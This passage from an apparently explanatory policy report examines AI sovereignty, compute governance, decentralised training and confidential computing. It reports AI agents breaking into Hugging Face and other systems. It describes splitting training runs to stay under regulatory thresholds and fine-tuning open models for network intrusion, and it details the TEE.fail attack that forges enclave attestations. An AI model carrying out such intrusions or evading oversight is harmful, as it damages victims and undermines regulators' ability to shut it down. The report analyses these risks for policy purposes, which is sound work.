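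A multinational model would also need customers. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief on Britain, argues that public money builds skills that foreign companies then use, because British institutions buy their AI from abroad. It calls for government to be the first big customer for domestic suppliers. If the member countries' hospitals and tax offices kept buying American services because they were better or more familiar, the partners would have paid for a model that hardly anyone used.

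The disagreement is about how much a country loses by using AI that is some months behind. If a slightly older model does nearly everything a ministry needs, open models and careful contracts are far cheaper than a consortium. If small leads in AI turn into large economic or military advantages, as Abecassis and colleagues fear, relying on open models and contracts leaves a country exposed. Current experience supports the cheaper course for routine administration, but provides much less evidence about defence or cyber security.

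### CERN, Airbus and the problem of speed

The blueprint's best-known precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Abecassis and colleagues take from CERN the idea that members contribute in proportion to their means. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and its first major accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in 1959. The states shared the cost of a machine that none of them wanted to build alone, and countries face a similar situation with a frontier training run.

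The comparison with CERN is weaker in other respects. CERN publishes its results, which lose no value when other countries read them, but a frontier model is valuable partly because rivals don't have it. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents. CERN's members could also use the accelerator for decades, whereas a leading model may be out of date within a year.

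Airbus is the better comparison because it sold a product against strong American competitors. In 1969, France and West Germany agreed to build its first aircraft, the A300, and airlines began flying it in 1974. The partners divided the work by part, with wings from Britain and fuselage sections from Germany. Engineers can't divide a training run that way because every site changes the same weights, but countries could split up the data preparation, safety testing and adaptation to different languages. Airbus became a serious competitor even though the A300 flew on American engines, which is encouraging for a consortium that would have to buy American chips. It didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003.

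An AI consortium would have much less time than Airbus, which took five years to get its first aircraft into service. If training costs kept growing at the blueprint's rate of 2.4 times a year, a run would cost about 80 times as much after five years. A budget agreed at the start would be far too small if the consortium trained its first model five years later. Even the modest French and British partnership took ten months from its first announcement to secure £894,000 of new British funding.

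Abecassis and colleagues accept that taking a long time to reach consensus has held back earlier projects, and that the precedents would need major changes. They propose that governments supervise the project but leave daily decisions to appointed managers. They would put the work in a few core facilities, fewer than there are member countries, and the project could rent computing at first. They would also bet on better methods instead of matching American spending, and they cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that got near the frontier for less money.

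Appointed managers would speed up the project once it existed, but they wouldn't help with the earlier bargaining over which countries get the facilities, who pays and who may hold the weights. A small group of willing countries could probably settle those questions faster than the whole EU, though it would have a smaller budget. Abecassis and colleagues add that the money wouldn't be wasted if the project fell short, since members would still gain researchers, datasets and computers. They concede, however, that only a model able to compete at the frontier would protect members from the dependency and weakness that prompted the proposal.

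## The case for keeping large-scale computing where regulators can see it

Home clusters and a jointly built model would both put more computing in more hands, which supporters of compute governance see as a drawback. Governments can currently identify and put pressure on the companies training the most powerful models, because the work happens in a few very large data centres. Supporters' strongest argument is that mistakes would be harder to undo. A company can switch off a dangerous model it hosts, but nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people run on their own machines.

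### Why regulators start with chips

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and the copies are hard to count. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating them because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

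The largest training runs are hard to hide, since Kryś and colleagues estimate that each uses about as much electricity as 80,000 households. Access is easy to refuse, because a chip maker can decline an order and a cloud company can close an account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and that only Samsung and Intel compete with it. Officials can also estimate how much computing a training run used. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

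*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares compute with uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and follow it from mine to reactor, which they can't do with knowledge of how to build a bomb. The comparison is useful but strained, because far more people have a harmless use for chips than for enriched uranium.

Most developers rent their chips, so a regulator may need to deal with only a few cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests four roles these companies could play: protecting developers' secrets, keeping records, checking what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. To bill customers, the companies already record which chips each one uses and for how long.

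### What the law requires above the thresholds

Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, so lawmakers treat the amount used as a warning sign. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

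These duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

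California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and equips officials to check their claims.

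The European and Californian thresholds cover different models. According to the figures Rahman collects, DeepSeek v3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Both laws may change. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace all three state laws. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

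Neither law provides an independent way to measure how much computing a developer has used. Ansari points out that regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain rely on companies to report their own computing honestly. This weakness is tolerable for now because there are few leading developers and their data centres are conspicuous, so a company that denied training a large model would have to explain what its data centre was for.

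### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

Kryś and colleagues call this risk compute structuring, by analogy with criminals who split a large deposit into small ones so that no bank reports it. Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and rents equal amounts from four cloud companies. Each company hosts one copy of the model, which trains on a quarter of the text, and the developer periodically combines the copies. Each company sees a customer using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold.

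Splitting training across several cloud companies doesn't change the developer's duty to notify the Commission, because the Act counts the total computing used to train the model. But if the developer never notified the Commission, none of the cloud companies could raise the alarm, since each sees only its own part of the training. Competitors don't normally share customer records, and privacy law limits what they could share.

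Until recently, training copies of a model on scattered hardware was impractical because the copies had to exchange data constantly. Newer algorithms let them train separately for longer, which cuts this traffic by a factor of up to 500. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try it. Rahman calculates that a determined developer could pass every existing threshold this way, at considerable extra cost, but thinks that tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting sites would restore oversight.

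### Dangerous abilities in more hands

Decentralised training could also give more groups a capable model, though it is only one of several ways to do so. Developers can already train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and better algorithms lower the cost of a given ability every year. Decentralised training would matter most if companies stopped releasing open weights, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, because volunteers could then work together to train models they could no longer download.

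A group could download an open-weight model that refuses to help with break-ins, then pool its machines to train the model to specialise in breaking into networks. The later stages of training suit scattered machines well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the weights change only occasionally, sometimes once per thousand attempts. Contributors mostly need to generate text and send it in. Kryś and colleagues note that a single high-end Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model as large as DeepSeek v3 if the model is compressed.

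The original developer could close a customer's account, but this group doesn't need one. The thresholds wouldn't help a regulator much either. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, so a fine-tuned DeepSeek v3 would still be at about a third of the European threshold. The Commission could designate it anyway, if it knew that the model existed and which provider to hold responsible.

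Whether this justifies intervention depends on how good such models become. The first models that startups trained across continents scored worse than others of similar size, though the startups were mostly trying to show that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve.

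### Runs that nobody can see

Eight advanced chips at 700 watts each draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than many electric showers. A few hundred offices with eight chips each would not stand out to a grid operator or a satellite analyst. Their internet traffic may not reveal them either, since the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is a precedent for pooling computing power on a large scale. It had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, it would in theory reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying this figure to model training, because training is a very different kind of work and how large a model scattered machines can train is a separate question.

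Folding@home was also public, because it needed publicity to recruit volunteers. Today's community projects likewise announce their runs and publish the results. The worry that regulators could fail to detect a run therefore applies mainly to a well-funded developer, or a government, that owns scattered hardware and wants to hide it. With a volunteer network, officials would probably know about the run but have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

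SB 53 would be hard to apply to decentralised training. Its duties apply to a "person" who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A thousand volunteers who trained such a model together might have no revenue, and a court would have to decide which of them was the developer.

### No way to switch it off

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI could be identified, so regulators had a company to question. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

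That month a panel advising the state's governor recommended letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California has no such power today, and the legislature would have to create it. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. The existing duty to report under SB 53 is also narrow. It mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and advocates of tougher rules want it to cover hackings like these.

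Regulators need someone to whom they can send a shutdown order. If a company hosts the model, they can send it to the company. If the developer has released the weights, regulators can still go to the data centres, because serving a large model to many people takes specialised clusters that few can afford. Kryś and colleagues fear a further step, a true peer-to-peer network, which was still only a goal in 2025. Any machine could join such a network without permission, members would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and there would be no central server. If one machine failed, the others would reorganise and carry on.

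This tolerance of failure makes such a network hard to stop. If a model running on one started breaking into hospital systems, a national regulator might trace a hundred of the machines and order their owners to disconnect them. The network would then shift the work to machines abroad, as it would after a power cut. The programmers who wrote the software could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. People in the decentralised AI community acknowledge this "no off-switch" problem, but had no clear solution when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

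Stolen or released weights raise the same problem without any network, since nobody can recall them. Ansari adds that nobody can patch them, and that people can remove or forge the records of where a model came from. With a hosted model, a regulator can allow a release, watch what happens and correct a mistake later, because the developer can change the model for every user at once. Whoever checks a model with released weights has to find any fault before the release. This is the best argument for caution about dispersal, and it gets stronger as models become more capable.

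The case for regulatory visibility applies much less to a health ministry running an open model on its own servers, because the ministry can turn the model off if it misbehaves.

### What decentralisation offers and which controls survive

Kryś and colleagues see two benefits in decentralised AI. Companies and individuals hold far more data than developers can find in public, including conversations, readings from cars and security-camera footage, and may be unwilling to hand it over. Federated learning could make some of it usable. But a camera's owner is rarely the person in the picture, so keeping the footage with the owner doesn't settle whether anyone should train on it. The other benefit is political, because cheap models that many people own together could stop individuals and countries from depending on a few providers.

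They also think that some controls would still work. Dispersed training lets developers use chips in different places but doesn't reduce the number they need, so governments can still limit who buys them. The largest companies can adopt any improvement the volunteers invent and would probably stay ahead. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover networking equipment and memory performance, since fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip.

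The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 members of both parties in Congress pushed for tighter rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China suggests that some chips get past these controls. The controls also depend on chipmaking staying concentrated. Ansari warns that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chips, and cites a model in which very strict controls speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry.

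### The power that comes with visibility

The same concentration that helps regulators also gives power to whoever controls the chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that concentrated computing is a bottleneck, and that BlockTrain, a method for training on consumer machines, would let networks of smaller groups train capable models. The paper cites the case for compute governance as evidence of how tight the bottleneck is.

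Ansari takes the objection seriously too. If chip-producing states could disable chips remotely, the United States above all would gain leverage over every country that imports them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people propose as a model, inspects with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Large AI firms could also shape the rules to keep out competitors, and an authoritarian government could use a list of chip owners to find its critics. The countries in the multinational plan would be buying American chips, so any controls that still work on dispersed chips would also work on theirs, despite their attempt at independence.

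Evidence could narrow this disagreement. Kryś and colleagues propose asking about marginal risk, the danger that decentralised AI adds to what people can already do with open models and rented chips. The most useful measurement would be the gap between the best decentralised models and the best commercial ones, especially in abilities such as hacking. If the gap stays at several years and defenders use that time well, regulators lose little by leaving the networks alone. If a network could match a model that a company had held back as too dangerous, it would be very hard to defend having no way to shut the network down.

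The case for keeping computing visible also depends on how governments use that visibility. California must publish its first summary of safety incidents by January 2027, and the Commission has only begun to enforce its rules. If oversight led companies to fix problems they would not have fixed on their own, that would support keeping computing visible. If officials mainly protected established firms or cut off foreign users, the case for dispersal would be stronger. The hackings of 2026 are mixed evidence. They came from models that well-known companies were running themselves, and knowing where the computing was did not prevent the attacks, but it meant California had a company it could sue.

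## Do secure enclaves protect data and models on someone else's computer?

If a health ministry rents its computing, shares it with partner countries or borrows it from a network of volunteers, outsiders will run at least some of the machines. Secure enclaves are the method closest to everyday use for keeping those outsiders out of the ministry's files. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, an ETH Zurich study, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) judge enclaves the only practical way at present to protect a language model while it runs. Enclaves work fairly well against an operator who attacks through software, but badly against one who can open the machine.

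### One prompt through a sealed server

Suppose the ministry wants a summary of one patient's record from a model on a rented server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

Early enclaves protected a single program. Intel's and AMD's current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, using keys that the operator's software never gets. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to work with than Intel's older single-program enclaves because ordinary AI software runs in it unchanged, but the user has to trust a full operating system instead of one small program.

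Before the ministry sends anything, it checks what the server is running. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the first software to load. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. That software fingerprints the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. An Intel-supplied program on the server then signs the results with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The ministry, or a checking service it trusts, verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the ministry approved. If a technician had added a line that saves every prompt to disk, the fingerprints would not match.

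The GPUs go through a similar check. The checker sends each one a random number, so that nobody can replay an old report. The GPU includes the number in its report and signs it with a temporary key created at start-up. A permanent key inside the chip signs the temporary key's certificate. The checker verifies the certificates, checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and compares the GPU's driver and firmware with NVIDIA's reference values.

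In EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues built, a key service holds the decryption keys and releases them to the AI program only after every check has passed. The key service itself runs in an enclave, which the ministry checks first. The ministry can then encrypt the patient's record so that only the sealed machine can open it.

To send the record to the GPUs, the processor encrypts it and puts the encrypted copy in memory that the operator can see. The GPUs then collect and decrypt it. The B200s also encrypt what they send one another. NVIDIA's older H100s don't, so a model spread over several of them has to send its traffic through the processor to keep it secret. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. Each new token of the summary returns along the same encrypted path to the virtual machine, which encrypts the finished summary and sends it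 to the ministry.

One weakness in this arrangement is in the management software rather than the chips. Cloud companies usually manage customers' programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrator can open a command line inside the sealed machine, with full privileges. EnclaveX therefore gives the keys to the AI program alone and turns off the operating system's tools for copying memory. In their tests, this added no measurable delay beyond that of the sealed machine itself. Some of the team work at Scontain, which makes software that EnclaveX uses, but the loophole is real, and a ministry buying confidential computing should ask who can log in to the sealed machine.

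### What the operator still sees

The operator carries the messages, so it knows when the ministry sends a request, roughly how long the record is and how long the answer takes. If a clinic normally sends ten requests a night and sends two hundred on Tuesday, the operator can guess that something happened there. The ministry can pad its messages to a standard length or send dummy requests, but it pays for the extra computing.

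The operator can also learn from how the sealed machine uses memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the host of a TDX machine could infer users' prompts to a Llama model without reading any of the machine's memory. A language model starts by looking up each piece of text in a table, where different words are stored in different places. The host can therefore learn a good deal about the text from roughly where in the table the model looks, even if it can't see the exact entry.

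AMD's own *TDXRay* notice classes the techniques as known and outside what AMD promises its enclaves will prevent, and advises programmers to write software whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets. That is sound advice for encryption code, and programmers in that field have followed it for years. But the programs that turn text into tokens were written for speed, and their lookups necessarily depend on the text. Until those programs change, a ministry should assume that a skilled and hostile operator could recover some prompts even from a sealed machine.

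### Guarding the weights

The same arrangement can protect a model's weights. The company that owns the model encrypts the weights before they leave its premises, and sets the key service to release the decryption key only to a sealed machine running an agreed program. That program answers questions and has no function for exporting the weights. The operator stores the encrypted weights, which take up a terabyte or more, but can't use them.

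The ministry can check the same attestation to confirm that the sealed machine is running the agreed program. If its experts have inspected that program, it also knows that the program doesn't keep patient records. The two sides have to trust the chip makers and agree on what the program may do, but they don't have to trust each other or the operator.

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but not whether that program can be trusted. If the model owner refuses to let anyone inspect the code, the ministry can confirm only that the program hasn't changed. An enclave also can't prevent distillation, because it sends the model's answers to users, who can train another model on them.

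### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same eight-GPU server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and so have an interest in reporting low losses, though they also publish their bad results. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100 for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. The table gives the share of throughput, the amount of text or training a server processes per second, that each team lost with protection on.

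| Who measured | Hardware and work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, answering requests, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, stock software | About 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-weight model | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, many requests at once | 11.5–20.2%, by a different formula |
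| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, short requests | 35–63% |

A buyer who loses 3% needs about 3% more chips to do the same work. A buyer who loses 35% needs 54% more.

The GPUs calculate almost as fast with protection on as off. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid trace it to the commands the processor sends to a GPU and the data GPUs send each other.

Each command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid tested vLLM, a popular program for running language models, with eight requests at a time. It sent about 185 separate commands for every round of new tokens, adding about 2.2 milliseconds. The round took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, so output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Recording a long series of commands once and having the GPU replay them all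 on a single instruction reduces the delay. In a stripped-down test program, this cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times. Handling more requests together also helps, because they share the same delay.

Protection also slows the stock version of SGLang, a rival to vLLM. SGLang normally prepares the next round of work while the GPU is still busy with the current one. With protection on, it has to wait for each new token to come back first, so the GPU sits idle in between. This reduced throughput by 34–39% with a model of 8 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting into a separate background task, which cut the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. When they wrote in June 2026, released versions didn't include the change, so a ministry that switches on protection and changes nothing else should expect the larger loss.

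Software patches do not remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. When a model is too big for one chip, the chips exchange partial results at every layer, and encryption slows those exchanges by 10–18%. The loss for the whole job depends on how much of the time the chips spend on these exchanges. If they spend a quarter of it on exchanges that run 10% slower, the job loses about 2.5%. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% with a 229-billion-weight model on eight chips and 1.5% on four, and the four chips delivered 94% of the eight-chip output. Training loses 10–13% because the chips exchange results constantly.

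The loss also depends on the kind of request, because chips exchange a lot of data while they read a prompt and very little while they write the answer. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the loss was 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and 1% when they were 2,048. Some of a health ministry's work, such as extracting diagnoses from old letters, combines long prompts with answers of a few words, so it is likely to lose more. In tests with short answers, one way of dividing a model among the chips lost 9% on 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% on 32,000-token ones. A different model, divided in a way that avoids the heaviest exchanges, lost 11% on the shorter prompts and only 2% on the longer ones. The ministry's engineers can therefore recover much of the loss if they know to divide the model this way.

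The tests on older chips used a single GPU each, so traffic between GPUs can't explain their results. Chrapek and colleagues measured the largest performance losses with small batches and short inputs, which is consistent with a fixed delay per command. Schambach and colleagues also saw the loss shrink, from 63% with one request at a time to 35% with 64 at a time. They used a small model with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, so there was little work over which to spread the delay.

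Wang and colleagues found that throughput on the larger of their two models stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and at about 40 without it. Their percentages are higher than they would be on the other teams' basis, because they divide the gap by the protected machine's output instead of the unprotected machine's. At 100 simultaneous requests, their smaller model handled 1.32 per second with protection and 1.54 without, which they report as a 16.7% gap but is a 14% loss on the usual basis. On that basis, their range is about 10–17%. They didn't look for the cause, and they advise others with a similar set-up to reserve 15–25% extra capacity.

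Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Chrapek and colleagues lost far less performance with an older version of vLLM than Asad and Grunseid did with a newer one, but their chips and models also differed. A buyer should run its own workload with and without the enclave before signing a contract, which takes an afternoon.

These studies did not measure the largest models, which run across several servers. Protection currently stops a GPU in one server from writing directly to a GPU in another, so the data has to pass through both servers' processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 gigabytes per second for this indirect route on rented H100s, against 40 for the direct one. A small model may not need a GPU. In the same study, which Intel partly funded, they ran a 7-billion-weight Llama model in a sealed machine on ordinary Intel processors and lost under 10% of throughput. For a hospital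 with only a few requests at a time, a protected GPU cost up to twice as much per token as those processors.

### How TEE.fail got past the seal

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack of the same name that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025. The researchers built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The second-hand parts cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. Two attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

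The attack exploits repetition in the encrypted data, without breaking the cipher. Whenever the processor writes the same value to the same place in memory under the same encryption key, it produces the same scrambled text. A clinic that replaced every diagnosis with a fixed code word would have a similar weakness. An outsider who knew that one patient had diabetes, and saw that patient's code word, could pick out every other patient with diabetes without learning the rest of the code. In the same way, when a program that handles a secret key repeatedly uses a small set of known values, someone who can recognise repeats can work out which values it used, and from those the key.

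A cipher can avoid this by mixing in a value that changes at every write. Intel's desktop enclaves did so, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped the changing value so that its server enclaves could protect up to a terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel has since discontinued the desktop version, partly because it was slow.

The most valuable secret the researchers extracted was an Intel attestation key, taken from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for a computer that has no seal. They also presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing NVIDIA's checks. If a dishonest operator had done this to the ministry, every check made before the patient's record was sent would have passed, and the operator could have read the record.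 The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a sealed machine on AMD's newest server processors.

### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD both said that their security guarantees do not cover the attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. In a notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel advises users to understand how well a machine's owner guards it.

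The companies have a fair point, since both had published these limits before the attack. But sellers of confidential computing often tell customers they no longer need to trust the operator, who is best placed to open the machine. Specialists can overstate the protection too. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks that EnclaveX withstands, though they built it on Intel's TDX, which Intel does not promise will resist such probing.

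Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption circuits in chips it has already sold, so owners of existing servers can't expect a repair. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust fix in new hardware wasn't realistic in 2026 either. Some recent Intel server chips have an optional integrity mode, in which the processor stores a short check value beside each line of memory so that it can detect changes to the data (Intel, 2026). This helps against Battering RAM, which interferes with memory, but not against a device that only reads data as it travels to and from memory.

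NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, treats a whole rack as one secure enclave. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which should make it easier to run very large models inside an enclave. Encryption alone doesn't prevent attacks like TEE.fail, which recorded traffic that was already encrypted. Buyers should ask NVIDIA whether the system encrypts the same data differently each time it writes them to memory.

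Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine, so locking the data centre doesn't prevent them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which AMD's Milan-generation server processors derive their attestation keys. The paper covers only that generation, which is several years old, but many data centres keep servers that long.

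### A guarded building and an anonymous host

A technician who wanted to use TEE.fail in a large cloud company's data centre would have to get the device past guards and biometric locks, attach it to a working server and remove it again without a colleague noticing. The owner of a server in a spare room faces none of these obstacles. The ministry therefore has good reason to rely on the machine in the data centre and very little reason to rely on the one in the spare room, even though both can produce the same valid attestation.

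Chuang and colleagues found that several blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their machine was. One of them, Secret Network, gave all its members the same master key, and the researchers showed that they could get this key by breaking into a single member's enclave.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building such a network, explains why adding hosts makes this worse. When many hosts run the same calculation, adding more makes the result more reliable, because a single honest host can expose a wrong answer. But adding hosts that hold a secret makes a leak more likely, because a single dishonest one can reveal it. If a hundred hosts hold the secret and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one will leak it is 63%. The essay suggests splitting the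 secret among hosts with multi-party computation, which slows the computation down.

According to the essay, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already vetted its members or began to, rather than admit anyone with a valid attestation. The author, whose company wants open networks, considers trust in a data centre's physical security the most practical approach available now.

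The ministry therefore still needs proof that the machine is in a guarded data centre, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide. Google Cloud sells the kind of sealed H100 machine that Wang and colleagues tested. The Ritual engineer explains that a customer who checks one of Google's TDX machines learns that the processor is a genuine Intel one and that the start-up software matches a file Google has published, but not that the machine belongs to Google. Anyone can download the same file, run it on an Intel server at home and produce an attestation that looks the same. Google also hasn't published the software's source code, so outsiders can't easily establish what it does. When the essay appeared, Google was reportedly working on a way to tie attestations to its own machines.

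Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a sealed machine is running there, but the Ritual engineer complains that the layer of Microsoft software underneath is hard to verify. Amazon signs its attestations too, though its Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's chips do. In each case the customer still has to trust the cloud company, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. A former Google engineer quoted in the essay thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the host. She defends a more modest aim for confidential computing, which is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a company to hand over customers' data.

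Several proposals would let owners vouch for their machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), an Intel draft, describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD already issues special attestation keys to cloud companies. Sakurai's alternative works across several makers' chips and lets any organisation, such as a bank or a hospital group, sign a certificate for each of its processors. The ministry's software would compare the identity number in the attestation with the one in the certificate, in a check that takes about five milliseconds. A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat the check, because the chip maker has tied each key to the processor it came from. Sakurai states that the scheme assumes the organisation keeps intruders away from its own machines, so a dishonest owner could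 still sign a certificate for a server and then open the server.

Enclaves therefore make sense for the ministry only on machines whose owner it can name, visit and sue. They are worth paying for there because they shut out most of the owner's staff and the other customers on the same hardware, and limit what an intruder can take through the network. They can't make a stranger's computer safe for patient records. Foresight hopes that home clusters could pay for themselves by selling idle capacity, but this limitation makes that less likely, at least when the buyers have confidential data.

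Model owners face the same problem when their model runs in a ministry's own building, where the ministry's technicians have unlimited physical access to a sealed copy of the weights. The owner has to rely on the ministry's honesty and its guards, much as the ministry relies on a cloud company's when it sends patient files abroad. Companies with the most valuable models have strong reason to refuse these terms, and no attestation can reassure them until chip makers change how their processors encrypt memory.

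## Can computing on encrypted data replace trust in hardware?

A sealed processor protects the ministry's files only as long as the machine's owner doesn't open the machine. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation (MPC) remove that condition, because the computers doing the work never hold readable data. With homomorphic encryption, the operator could copy everything in the server's memory and learn little more than the rough length of the patient's record. So far, both methods run only small language models. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, estimates that homomorphic encryption makes a language model about 10,000 times slower.

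### Arithmetic on numbers the server can't read

Most work on encrypted neural networks uses a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors' initials. It handles approximate decimal numbers, which suits AI because models tolerate small errors. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small random errors. Nobody has found a fast way to solve them or proved that none exists.

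The ministry turns a passage of text into numbers on its own computer, packs thousands of them into one encrypted block, called a ciphertext, and sends it to the server. It also sends evaluation keys, which let the server calculate but not decrypt. In Yu, Soto and colleagues' *Cachemir* (2026), an encrypted version of Meta's Llama-3-8B model, each ciphertext has 32,768 slots, each holding one number. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate one, which moves every number by the same number of slots.

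These three operations are enough for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model. Suppose a ciphertext holds 5 and 6, and the model's weights are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. An ordinary computer would work out 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The server can't pick out the 5 or the 6, so it works on the whole block:

1. It multiplies (5, 6) by (1, 4) to get (5, 24).
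2. It rotates (5, 6) to get (6, 5), and multiplies that by (2, 3) to get (12, 15).
3. It adds the two results to get (17, 39).

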